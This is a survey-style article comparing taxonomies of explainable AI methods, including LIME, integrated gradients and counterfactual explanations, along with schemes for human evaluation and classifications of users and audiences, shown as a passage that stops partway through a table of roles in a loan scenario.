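# Taxonomies of explainable AI methods compared: users, shallow models and deep learning

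## What explanation methods do and the basic ways to divide them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Its tools are explanation methods, which are procedures that produce information meant to help a person understand a model or one of its outputs. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) draws on 30 surveys published since 2022, which together cover more than 100 algorithms. Researchers have tried to organize these methods into taxonomies, but the taxonomies disagree, partly because a request to "explain this" can mean several things.

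A loan applicant turned down by a bank's model might want to know which entries on her form counted against her and how heavily, what would have had to be different for her to be approved, or how the model decides about applicants in general. Scores for income, debts and other entries answer the first question, but they do not show how much more she would need to earn. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant refused on £30,000 a year who would have got the loan on £45,000. That helps the applicant, but it is almost no help to a regulator who wants to know how the model treats everyone else.

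Practitioners face the same ambiguity. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), which presents IBM's open-source toolkit of that name, describes a financial institution whose data scientists asked four questions about each model: which features matter most in general, which ones drove a given decision, what minimal changes to the features would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs get the same decision. Each question called for different methods from the toolkit.

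Courts have also considered what counts as an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In its ruling on the dispute, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to say how far a change in those data would have changed the result.

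### Shallow models, deep networks and black boxes

How hard these questions are to answer depends on the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) calls a machine-learning model shallow if it does not consist of layers of neural units. Decision trees (a branching series of tests), random forests (many trees whose outputs the model combines) and support vector machines (which draw a boundary between classes) are shallow. A deep network has many layers of neural units, and each unit computes a simple function of the previous layer's outputs. A black box is a model whose reasoning a person cannot follow by looking at it.

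Models differ greatly in size. IBM's researchers built a credit model that consists of two rules with three conditions each, which a loan officer could check by hand. ResNet, a deep network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Nobody could follow that computation by reading the parameters, even with access to all of them.

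Shallow models can also be hard to read. A random forest of a thousand trees is shallow but still a black box, and even a single decision tree becomes a black box if it grows large enough.

Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as something a model actively does. Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainable models are always interpretable, but that interpretable models are not always explainable. Arya and colleagues use the words more or less interchangeably. Below, "explainability" covers both senses, and "interpretability" appears only where a named author distinguishes the two.

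### Three divisions that most taxonomies share

Almost all taxonomies share three divisions, which Speith (2022) found to be a common core of the papers he compared in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*.

**By design or post-hoc.** A model is explainable by design if people can understand it because of how it was built. Papers also call such models transparent, intrinsic or ante-hoc. IBM's two-rule credit model is an example. A post-hoc method explains a model that has already been trained, for instance by training a small decision tree, called a surrogate model, to imitate a bank's black box.

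Many researchers assume that explainability by design reduces accuracy. Speith reports this view, and also that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees, arguing that understandable models can handle most problems given enough time and expertise. The credit model offers some support for her argument, since it reached 72% accuracy on a public dataset of home-equity credit lines, where the best model of any kind reached about 74%. This result comes from one table of credit data, so it is weak evidence about images or text. Models that are explainable by design can also be more complex than a handful of rules. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a lending model that resembles a two-layer neural network but splits into subscales, each with a meaning a person can name.

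A **local** explanation concerns one output, such as one applicant's refusal, while a **global** explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as a ranking of the features that matter most across all applicants. The distinction is not entirely firm, since someone may be able to trace one applicant's path through a huge decision tree without understanding the tree as a whole. Some authors add a "cohort" level between the two, for explanations that hold for a group of cases.

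A **model-agnostic** method needs only to send inputs to a model and read the outputs, so it works on any model. For example, it might blank out one entry on the loan form and measure how the score changes. A **model-specific** method relies on the internals of one family of models, as a procedure for reading rules off decision trees does. *ReasonX* (2026) describes its method for decision trees as conditionally model-agnostic, because the tree can itself be a surrogate for a black box. The condition is fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate matches what the black box does. If fidelity is poor, an explanation can be accurate for the surrogate but wrong about the black box.

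*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still sorts methods by these three divisions and treats them as independent. It observes that most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. The divisions are not quite independent, however. Speith points out that the choice between model-agnostic and model-specific arises only for post-hoc methods, since a model that is explainable by design has no separate explanation procedure that could be applied to another model. That leaves six workable combinations rather than eight.

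Three post-hoc methods turn up in one classification after another, and it is hard to judge where they belong without knowing how they work.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a model may be far too complicated to summarise overall and still behave almost like a straight line close to one particular input. The procedure goes like this:

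1. Split the input into parts a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Record each part as present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many altered copies by switching random parts off. For an image, that means greying out patches.
3. Run every copy through the model and note the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
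5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on how many parts it may use. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME picks the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $G$ is the set of simple models on offer, $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the input $x$. For linear explanations Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error,

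$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy in the form the model accepts, $z'$ is the same copy as a string of ones and zeros, and $D$ is a distance. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as it gets further from the original. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero up to the cap on the number of parts and infinite beyond it.

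In one example from the LIME paper, a support vector machine trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that, for one post, the model relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model would have failed on posts from anywhere else, but this could not be seen from its accuracy on the held-out posts.

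Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone is in every patch. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful, although the samples can be used to estimate how bad the fit is. Wachter and colleagues found that local surrogates can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable, and they doubt that a layperson could reason with such estimates. This is a real difficulty, because someone has to choose how large "nearby" is, and the data do not determine that choice.

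LIME builds a surrogate model but shows the user a feature attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed. Taxonomists have classified it under both categories.

### Integrated gradients: adding up sensitivity along a path

Integrated gradients also produces a feature attribution, but in a quite different way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from a defect in the obvious approach, which is to use the gradient, or how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. A network's output often flattens out, so the gradient can be zero even for a feature that matters. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although $x$ is the only reason the output is not 0.

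Their remedy is to choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and to collect gradients all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The score for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For example, let $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, with input $(2,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The points on the line from the baseline to the input are $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ on the line, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1.5. Multiplying by the change in $x_1$, which is 2, gives a score of 3. For $x_2$, the gradient is $2\alpha$, the integral is 1 and the change is 3, so the score is also 3. The two scores add up to the output, 6. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input would instead give two scores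 of 6, which add up to twice the output.

The scores always sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Users can check the computation against it. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and if the scores don't add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the user adds steps. With 20 steps, the example gives 3.15 for each feature, which is 5% too high.

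The scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline moves to $(1,1)$, the same input gets scores of 2 and 3, which sum to 5 because the output at the new baseline is already 1. A black image is a fairly natural baseline for a picture, but it is much less clear what baseline to use for a loan applicant, since an applicant with no income is hardly neutral.

The scores also don't show whether inputs interact. The function $1.5x_1+x_2$ gets the same scores, 3 and 3, at $(2,3)$ from a zero baseline, but its inputs contribute independently, whereas in the product neither input has any effect when the other is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that they have not addressed interactions between features.

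Sundararajan and colleagues argue that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. These results favor the method only if a reader wants those axioms to hold. For $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley method, which averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to actual value, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

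Integrated gradients is post-hoc and local. It needs gradients, so it suits deep networks but not random forests, whose output changes in jumps.

### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that flips the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally the smallest one, that would have produced a different output. The £45,000 salary is an example. The explanation contains no scores and does not describe how the model works. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage because the applicant can act on the explanation without the bank revealing its trade secrets.

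To find one, they hold the trained model $f$ fixed and search over inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

In this formula $x'$ is the altered input (not a baseline) and $y'$ is the output the applicant would like. The squared term pulls the model's output towards $y'$, while $d$ keeps the altered input close to the real one. The search starts with a small $\lambda$ and raises it until the output is near enough to the target. For the distance they suggest

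$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much that feature varies across the data. Dividing by it makes a pound of income and a year of age comparable. Summing absolute differences, rather than squares, favours answers that change a few features and leave the rest alone.

The choice of distance strongly affects the results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then looked for the changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 for race, although the data coded race only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual grade-point average was −1.6 and another's was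 8.4. Rescaling the features brought the grade-point averages back into a sensible range.

The experiment also produced counterfactuals for black students that changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the model's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because there are usually several ways to get a different result and it describes only one. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set, but someone still has to choose it, and a bank could choose the counterfactuals that embarrass it least.

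The same mathematics produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small for a person to see but make a classifier change its answer. These changes are also minimal, but they are worthless as explanations to a layperson. The altered input therefore has to be realistic as well as close to the original.

Counterfactual explanations are post-hoc and local, but whether they are model-agnostic depends on whether one is classifying the kind of explanation or the algorithm that finds it. The explanation contains only inputs and outputs, but the 2017 search method used a gradient-based optimiser, and most shallow models do not provide gradients.

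### What a taxonomy is for, and how one fails

With over a hundred explanation methods available, the most practical use of a taxonomy is to help people find a suitable one. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents its taxonomy as a decision tree of questions for the user. An applicant who wants to know what to change about her own case reaches a contrastive method in a few steps. Some branches end in a question mark, which marks a gap where the toolkit had no method. A taxonomy also helps people see which methods are comparable. It makes sense to ask whether LIME or integrated gradients gives better feature scores, but very little sense to ask whether either is better than a counterfactual.

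Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) set a stricter standard in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, a paper from a neighbouring field. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive categories, so that every object fits exactly one category in each dimension. A useful taxonomy is also concise, robust enough to tell objects apart, comprehensive, open to extension, and explanatory rather than merely descriptive. They do not think a best taxonomy exists, and they say builders should choose criteria based on what users need the taxonomy for.

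Explanation methods are hard to sort into categories that don't overlap or leave methods out. Speith found that several taxonomies list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as parallel categories. LIME fits all four, because the first describes how an explanation is produced, the second its result, the third how it is displayed and the fourth its scope. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that counterfactuals fell outside the existing taxonomies, which were based on the assumption that an explanation conveys something of a model's internal logic.

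Some overlap between categories is legitimate. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that hybrid methods, such as a counterfactual search guided by attribution scores, can carry several valid labels, and proposes recording the order of operations alongside them. Speith allows categories to overlap in some dimensions of his own taxonomy. That seems right for a method that produces two things, but it doesn't justify overlap between categories that answer different questions. Adding dimensions until everything fits also has a drawback. One scheme Speith reviewed lists more than 30, and he objects that with so many, the overview is lost.

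## Classes of human evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies ways of testing explanations rather than the methods that produce them. Its three classes differ in whether people take part and in how close the task is to real work. LIME could appear in all three, depending on how a researcher tested it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that researchers at the time relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then look for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these judgements were reasonable to a point, but nobody could use them to compare a model that relies on a few features with one that relies on a few typical examples.

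### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim think that some systems, such as software that sorts letters by postal code, do not need explaining. They consider an explanation unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if engineers have studied the problem so well in practice that users trust the system despite its flaws. Aircraft collision avoidance presumably meets the second condition.

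They argue that the need arises when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that people cannot write down everything they want from the system. A bank may want a fair lending model, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to put into code. Even if the bank rules out discrimination against particular groups, the model may have other biases that nobody thought of. A clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and scientists cannot state in advance what would count as new knowledge.

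Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A radar operator who is unsure where a missile is can quantify the error and reason with it, but nobody can quantify a requirement that was never written down. An explanation helps by making gaps in the specification visible to someone who can judge them. This is also a reason to test explanations on people, since a formula for explanation quality is itself a specification and may be incomplete.

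### Three levels of testing, on one chest X-ray

For example, a deep network might score chest X-rays for lung lesions, and a heatmap might colour the regions that contributed to each score. The heatmap is a feature attribution displayed as an image.

An application-grounded evaluation uses real people and a real task, so here radiologists would make diagnoses. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran this test with 113 radiologists and 50 X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. Everyone saw the network's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw the heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap added.

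Both groups caught 90.4% of the images with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy images without the heatmap and about 77% with it. The heatmap also made them more likely to agree with the network. They followed its correct predictions more often (82.1% with the heatmap, 72.4% without) but overruled its wrong ones less often (50.8% against 57.7%). The last difference is uncertain, because the network's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images. In a parallel experiment, 48 Siemens factory workers inspected images of circuit boards, and heatmaps raised the share of wrong predictions they overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%.

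A human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay people can take part, which makes the experiment cheaper and larger. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, and working out what would have to change to get a different output. For the X-ray, a researcher could show lay people the image with its heatmap and ask whether the network reported a lesion. They need no medical training, because the right answer is whatever the network reported, even if the network was wrong. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes such a prediction test on a different image classifier. Participants predicted its output correctly 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without, a gain that only just reached statistical significance.

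A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy for quality. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, catalogue dozens of uses of one such proxy, incremental deletion. A program removes pixels in the order in which the heatmap ranks them and records the network's score after each step. Suppose the score for "lesion" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the program deletes the top-ranked 5% of pixels, but only to 0.85 when it deletes a random 5%. The top-ranked pixels then matter to the network's score. However, an X-ray with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of the drop.

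Results at one level need not carry over to another. If the network had learned to read a hospital's label in the corner of the film, a heatmap that highlighted the label would do very well on the deletion test. Lay people could probably learn to predict the network's output from it too. But the heatmap would help a radiologist only by warning her not to rely on the network, which neither of those tests measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend proxies mainly where human experiments have already validated them, but also allow them for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim.

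### Dimensions of tasks and methods

They also wanted to know which results would transfer from one application to another. They imagine a grid with a row for each real task and a column for each method. A cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Matrix factorisation, a technique familiar from recommender systems, would then approximate the performance of method $m$ on task $t$ as

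$$P_{tm}\approx u_t\cdot v_m$$

where $u_t$ and $v_m$ are short lists of numbers learned from the filled cells. These numbers would be the hidden dimensions of interpretability, and they could predict which method to try on a new task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim guess what the dimensions would be. Tasks might differ in whether the user needs a global or a local explanation, which part of the problem is incompletely specified and how badly, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. For methods, they start from the "cognitive chunk", the basic unit of an explanation. Methods might differ in what the chunks are, how many there are, whether they form a hierarchy, how they combine, and how the explanation conveys uncertainty. For example, a LIME explanation of a newsgroup post uses words as its chunks, limits their number, and combines them by simple addition.

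Doshi-Velez and Kim treat local and global as needs of the task, whereas most taxonomies treat them as properties of the method. Their approach seems the better starting point for someone choosing a method, since the need comes first. The grid would take a great deal of work to build. Senoner and colleagues needed 113 radiologists to compare one kind of explanation with none on one task.

### How often researchers test with people

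Tests with people are in the minority in every count, although the counts differ widely. The lowest figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained terms that suggested testing with people. The team read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had evaluated their explanations with people.

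The true share is almost certainly higher, because nobody on the team read the other 18,001 papers and the search terms had a gap. The search paired "human" and "user" with words such as "experiment", "evaluation" and "feedback" but not with "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. What they found in the 128 papers is in some ways more worrying than the percentage. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the output explainable.

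Nauta and colleagues read all 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found user studies in 22% of the papers. Of those studies, 23% used domain experts, so application-grounded tests appeared in about 5% of the papers. A third of the papers offered only convincing-looking examples as evidence. Quantitative testing became somewhat more common over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed around 20%.

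A newer count shows no sign of improvement. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the 2023 and 2024 machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Of these papers, 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, roughly what this literature also calls fidelity. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The fall from Nauta and colleagues' 22% to 11% may not be a real decline, because the earlier count also covered nine other conferences. Neither team covered human–computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

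A low count is not necessarily a fault, because under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule a paper that claims only to produce sparser models needs no participants. But many papers claim more. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites research in which 97% of the reviewed works presented explanations as serving users, though most included no user study.

### Persuasive explanations

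More testing with people would not help much if they reward the wrong qualities in an explanation. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the user. By this definition, LIME's cap on the number of parts is a mildly persuasive device. When a user misunderstands the problem, an explanation that fits the misunderstanding can score better than a more faithful one. Herman expects publication to make this worse, because researchers publish and imitate whatever scores highest without knowing why it did.

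Herman's first remedy is to build the faithful explanation before adapting it to readers. A researcher might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and check it against the model without involving people before cutting it to ten levels. Gilpin and colleagues, who also match evaluations to types of method, took up the objection in 2018. They call it "fundamentally unethical" to win trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand. They want researchers to judge a method on all its explanations, from the simplest to the most complete.

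Evidence from *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations, supports the worry. Participants in its experiments found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

The objection has much less force against tests of performance. Someone who tries to predict a model's output or catch its errors succeeds or fails regardless of how much she likes the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, measured both liking and performance. They showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, made a recommendation and explained it with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

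Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. Choosing an explanation by preference, however, would have left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the photographs. They did about equally well with either when the AI was right.

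A companion experiment by Buçinca and colleagues complicates the answer to Herman. They asked 183 other people to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. Accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation, and this time 62% preferred the photographs. Although the prediction task had a right answer, it did not reveal the difference between the explanations that mattered in the real task. The researchers attribute this to the fact that predicting the AI forces people to study its reasons, whereas people making their own decisions can skip them. Both results held when they repeated the experiments. However, they wrote the explanations by hand, so the results apply to explanation formats rather than any particular explanation method.

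The meal experiment also shows a weakness in the three levels. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe application-grounded tests as using domain experts, but Buçinca and colleagues classify their test with lay participants as application-grounded because ordinary eaters are the intended users. Expertise and realism often go together, but a single scale cannot represent a test that has only one of them.

### Language models in place of participants

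Since experiments with people are slow and expensive, several teams have tried using language models in place of the participants. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, these tests are functionally grounded, because no people take part and the model's answers are a proxy for theirs. The tests don't fit this class perfectly, since Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind formal measures such as sparsity. But Nauta and colleagues had already listed the "simulated user study" among tests without users, with the 2016 LIME paper as one of two examples.

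The scheme also implies that any stand-in for human participants would need to be validated against real ones. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, reran one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied by model. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 models take part in adaptations of five human studies. The average correlation between how people and models ranked the explanations was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones.

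That is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions has a 50% chance of scoring 0.5 or better. In one of these three studies, in which 70 healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a model, two of the 14 language models scored −0.5. Some language models also have too much knowledge to stand in for laypeople. On a text-classification task, they did so well without explanations that adding them could help only a little.

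Kenny and colleagues do explain why a ranking can survive even when a language model's individual scores are off. Let $\mu_i$ be the average human score for explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the language model's error on it. The model is certain to put two explanations in the right order if

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

Two badly calibrated thermometers can likewise show which room is warmer, provided their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. The substitutes are therefore most reliable when explanations differ greatly, and a small human study would also detect such a difference.

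Evidence from outside explainability also gives reason for caution. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of their 30 participants. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work in which different models gave significantly different patterns of responses to the same description of a person. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) holds that researchers making claims about people have to show that a substitute for human participants matches them, rather than assume it.

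Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to narrow down the candidates before a test with people, which seems a sensible use of an imperfect proxy. Asking language models for ratings is riskier. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.693, but the team does not treat them as a direct substitute. One quality it rated was faithfulness, which nobody can determine just by reading an explanation. If people favour persuasive explanations, a language model that predicts their ratings well will also rate those explanations highly.

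## Classifications by user and audience

Doshi-Velez and Kim expected a user's time and prior knowledge to affect which explanation works, but they did not divide users into types. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) did so for deep networks in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*. They distinguish two kinds of expert and four kinds of lay user, and one person can be several of these at once.

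Ras and colleagues use a self-driving car as their example. The two experts are the engineer, who experiments with networks until one can find and label the objects in a video, and the developer, who builds that network into a planning system that decides what the car does. The owner is the company that puts the planning system into its cars, and the end user buys a car and travels in it. The data subjects are everyone and everything the car records, including pedestrians, houses and other cars. Ras and colleagues reserve the word "stakeholder" for outsiders with a legitimate interest, such as a government that regulates the cars or an insurer that has to assess their risk. Later schemes mostly use the word for everyone involved.

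Ras and colleagues define lay users by what they don't need to know. They include car manufacturers because a manufacturer can buy a planning system without knowing how the network inside it works. But a manufacturer may well employ people who do know, so the label "owner" doesn't reliably show how technical an explanation can be.

The six users have different questions. The engineer wants to know how the network's settings affect its performance, and the developer wants to know how it behaves in the situations where the product will be used. The owner may ask how far the network is responsible for a malfunction. The end user may ask why the car doesn't perform as advertised. Data subjects and outside stakeholders mostly have ethical and legal concerns. Under European data protection law, an owner or end user can be the "data controller", who must give the data subject meaningful information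 about the logic of an automated decision.

Ras and colleagues group these questions by what might have gone wrong. A network dysfunctions when it fails to operate as intended, for instance because of a bug. It misfunctions when it has side effects that people find unacceptable. Experts normally need to understand the system's basic processes so that they can repair a dysfunction, while lay users tend to suspect a misfunction and want a local explanation of one outcome. This is the closest the chapter comes to a rule for matching users to types of method, but the self-driving car example includes an exception, since an insurer assessing the risk of a whole fleet is a lay user who needs a global explanation.

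### What Ras and colleagues ask of an explanation method

They also list the properties that any explanation method should have:

- **Fidelity** is arguably the most important property in their view, because an unfaithful explanation can't be valid.
- **Interpretability** is how much real insight the user gains. It has two parts: clarity, which means that the explanation is unambiguous, and parsimony, which means that it is simple.
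- **Generalizability** is the range of network architectures on which the method works.
- **Explanatory power** is the number of different kinds of question the method can answer.

The type of user matters mainly for interpretability. A method's faithfulness doesn't depend on who reads the result, but the right degree of parsimony depends partly on the reader's abilities. Ras and colleagues use these properties to assess three classes of method (rule extraction, attribution and intrinsic methods). They rate rules as clearer than heatmaps because even two users of the same type can interpret the same heatmap differently. They also say a set of rules has to be "small enough", but give no number because the right size depends on whether the reader is an expert.

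They concluded in 2018 that existing methods served only experts, because people needed to know how a network works to interpret the results. They knew of no explanation methods for lay users. This was slightly overstated, since Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 with people such as loan applicants in mind. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) report that most deployed explanation technology still serves AI engineers rather than end users.

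Ras and colleagues identify two concerns that explanation methods can hardly address: bias in the training data and suspicion of unfair outcomes. A method may show which features a network has learned, but someone must then check those features for bias by other means. Data subjects, who have the least control over the system, worry most about unfairness, so the methods of 2018 were least useful to them.

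### Nine goals and their audiences

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defined explainability relative to an audience, because the audience determines which details count as an explanation and whether those details make anything clear. They collected nine goals of explainability from the literature and paired each with its main audiences.

| Goal | What the explanation should help people do | Main audiences |
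|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Judge whether the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected by decisions |
| Causality | Find possible causes to test further | Domain experts, managers, regulators |
| Transferability | See where else the model could work | Domain experts, data scientists |
| Informativeness | Relate the model's output to their own decision | Everyone |
| Confidence | Judge whether the model is stable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
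| Fairness | Spot bias | People affected by decisions, regulators |
| Accessibility | Take part in development without technical training | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions |
| Interactivity | Adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, people affected by decisions |
| Privacy awareness | Judge whether the model exposes private data | People affected by decisions, regulators |

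Pairing goals with audiences does not separate the audiences very well. Domain experts and people affected by decisions each have six of the nine goals, and they share three. The literature also covered the goals unevenly. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite more than 100 papers for informativeness, a goal for every audience, and one for privacy.

The pairing also doesn't affect where any method sits in their taxonomy, which is a tree. The tree first separates models that are explainable by design from post-hoc methods, then divides the post-hoc methods by the models they work on, the type of explanation, the algorithm and the type of data. No branch depends on who will read the explanation. For example, their table of goals cites the LIME paper under trustworthiness, transferability, informativeness and accessibility, which together cover every audience, but the tree classifies LIME as a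 model-agnostic method that explains by simplification for every reader.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, as explainable by design. They add that it can fall into both the explainable-by-design and post-hoc categories, depending on who has to interpret it, because non-experts may need help such as a visualisation. They cite an experiment in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies, such as "8 in every 1,000 people". Yet their summary of model types lists post-hoc analysis of regression as "Not needed". Their definition of explainability depends on the audience, so to apply it consistently they would have needed a separate entry for each audience.

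### Roles around one loan decision

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, classify people by their relationship to the system. They define six roles and distinguish people's possible desire for explanations of particular outputs from a desire for information about the system's inner workings and training data. They apply the roles to several scenarios, including a loan application.

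| Role | In the loan scenario | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or software firm that built the system | Explanations and inner workings |
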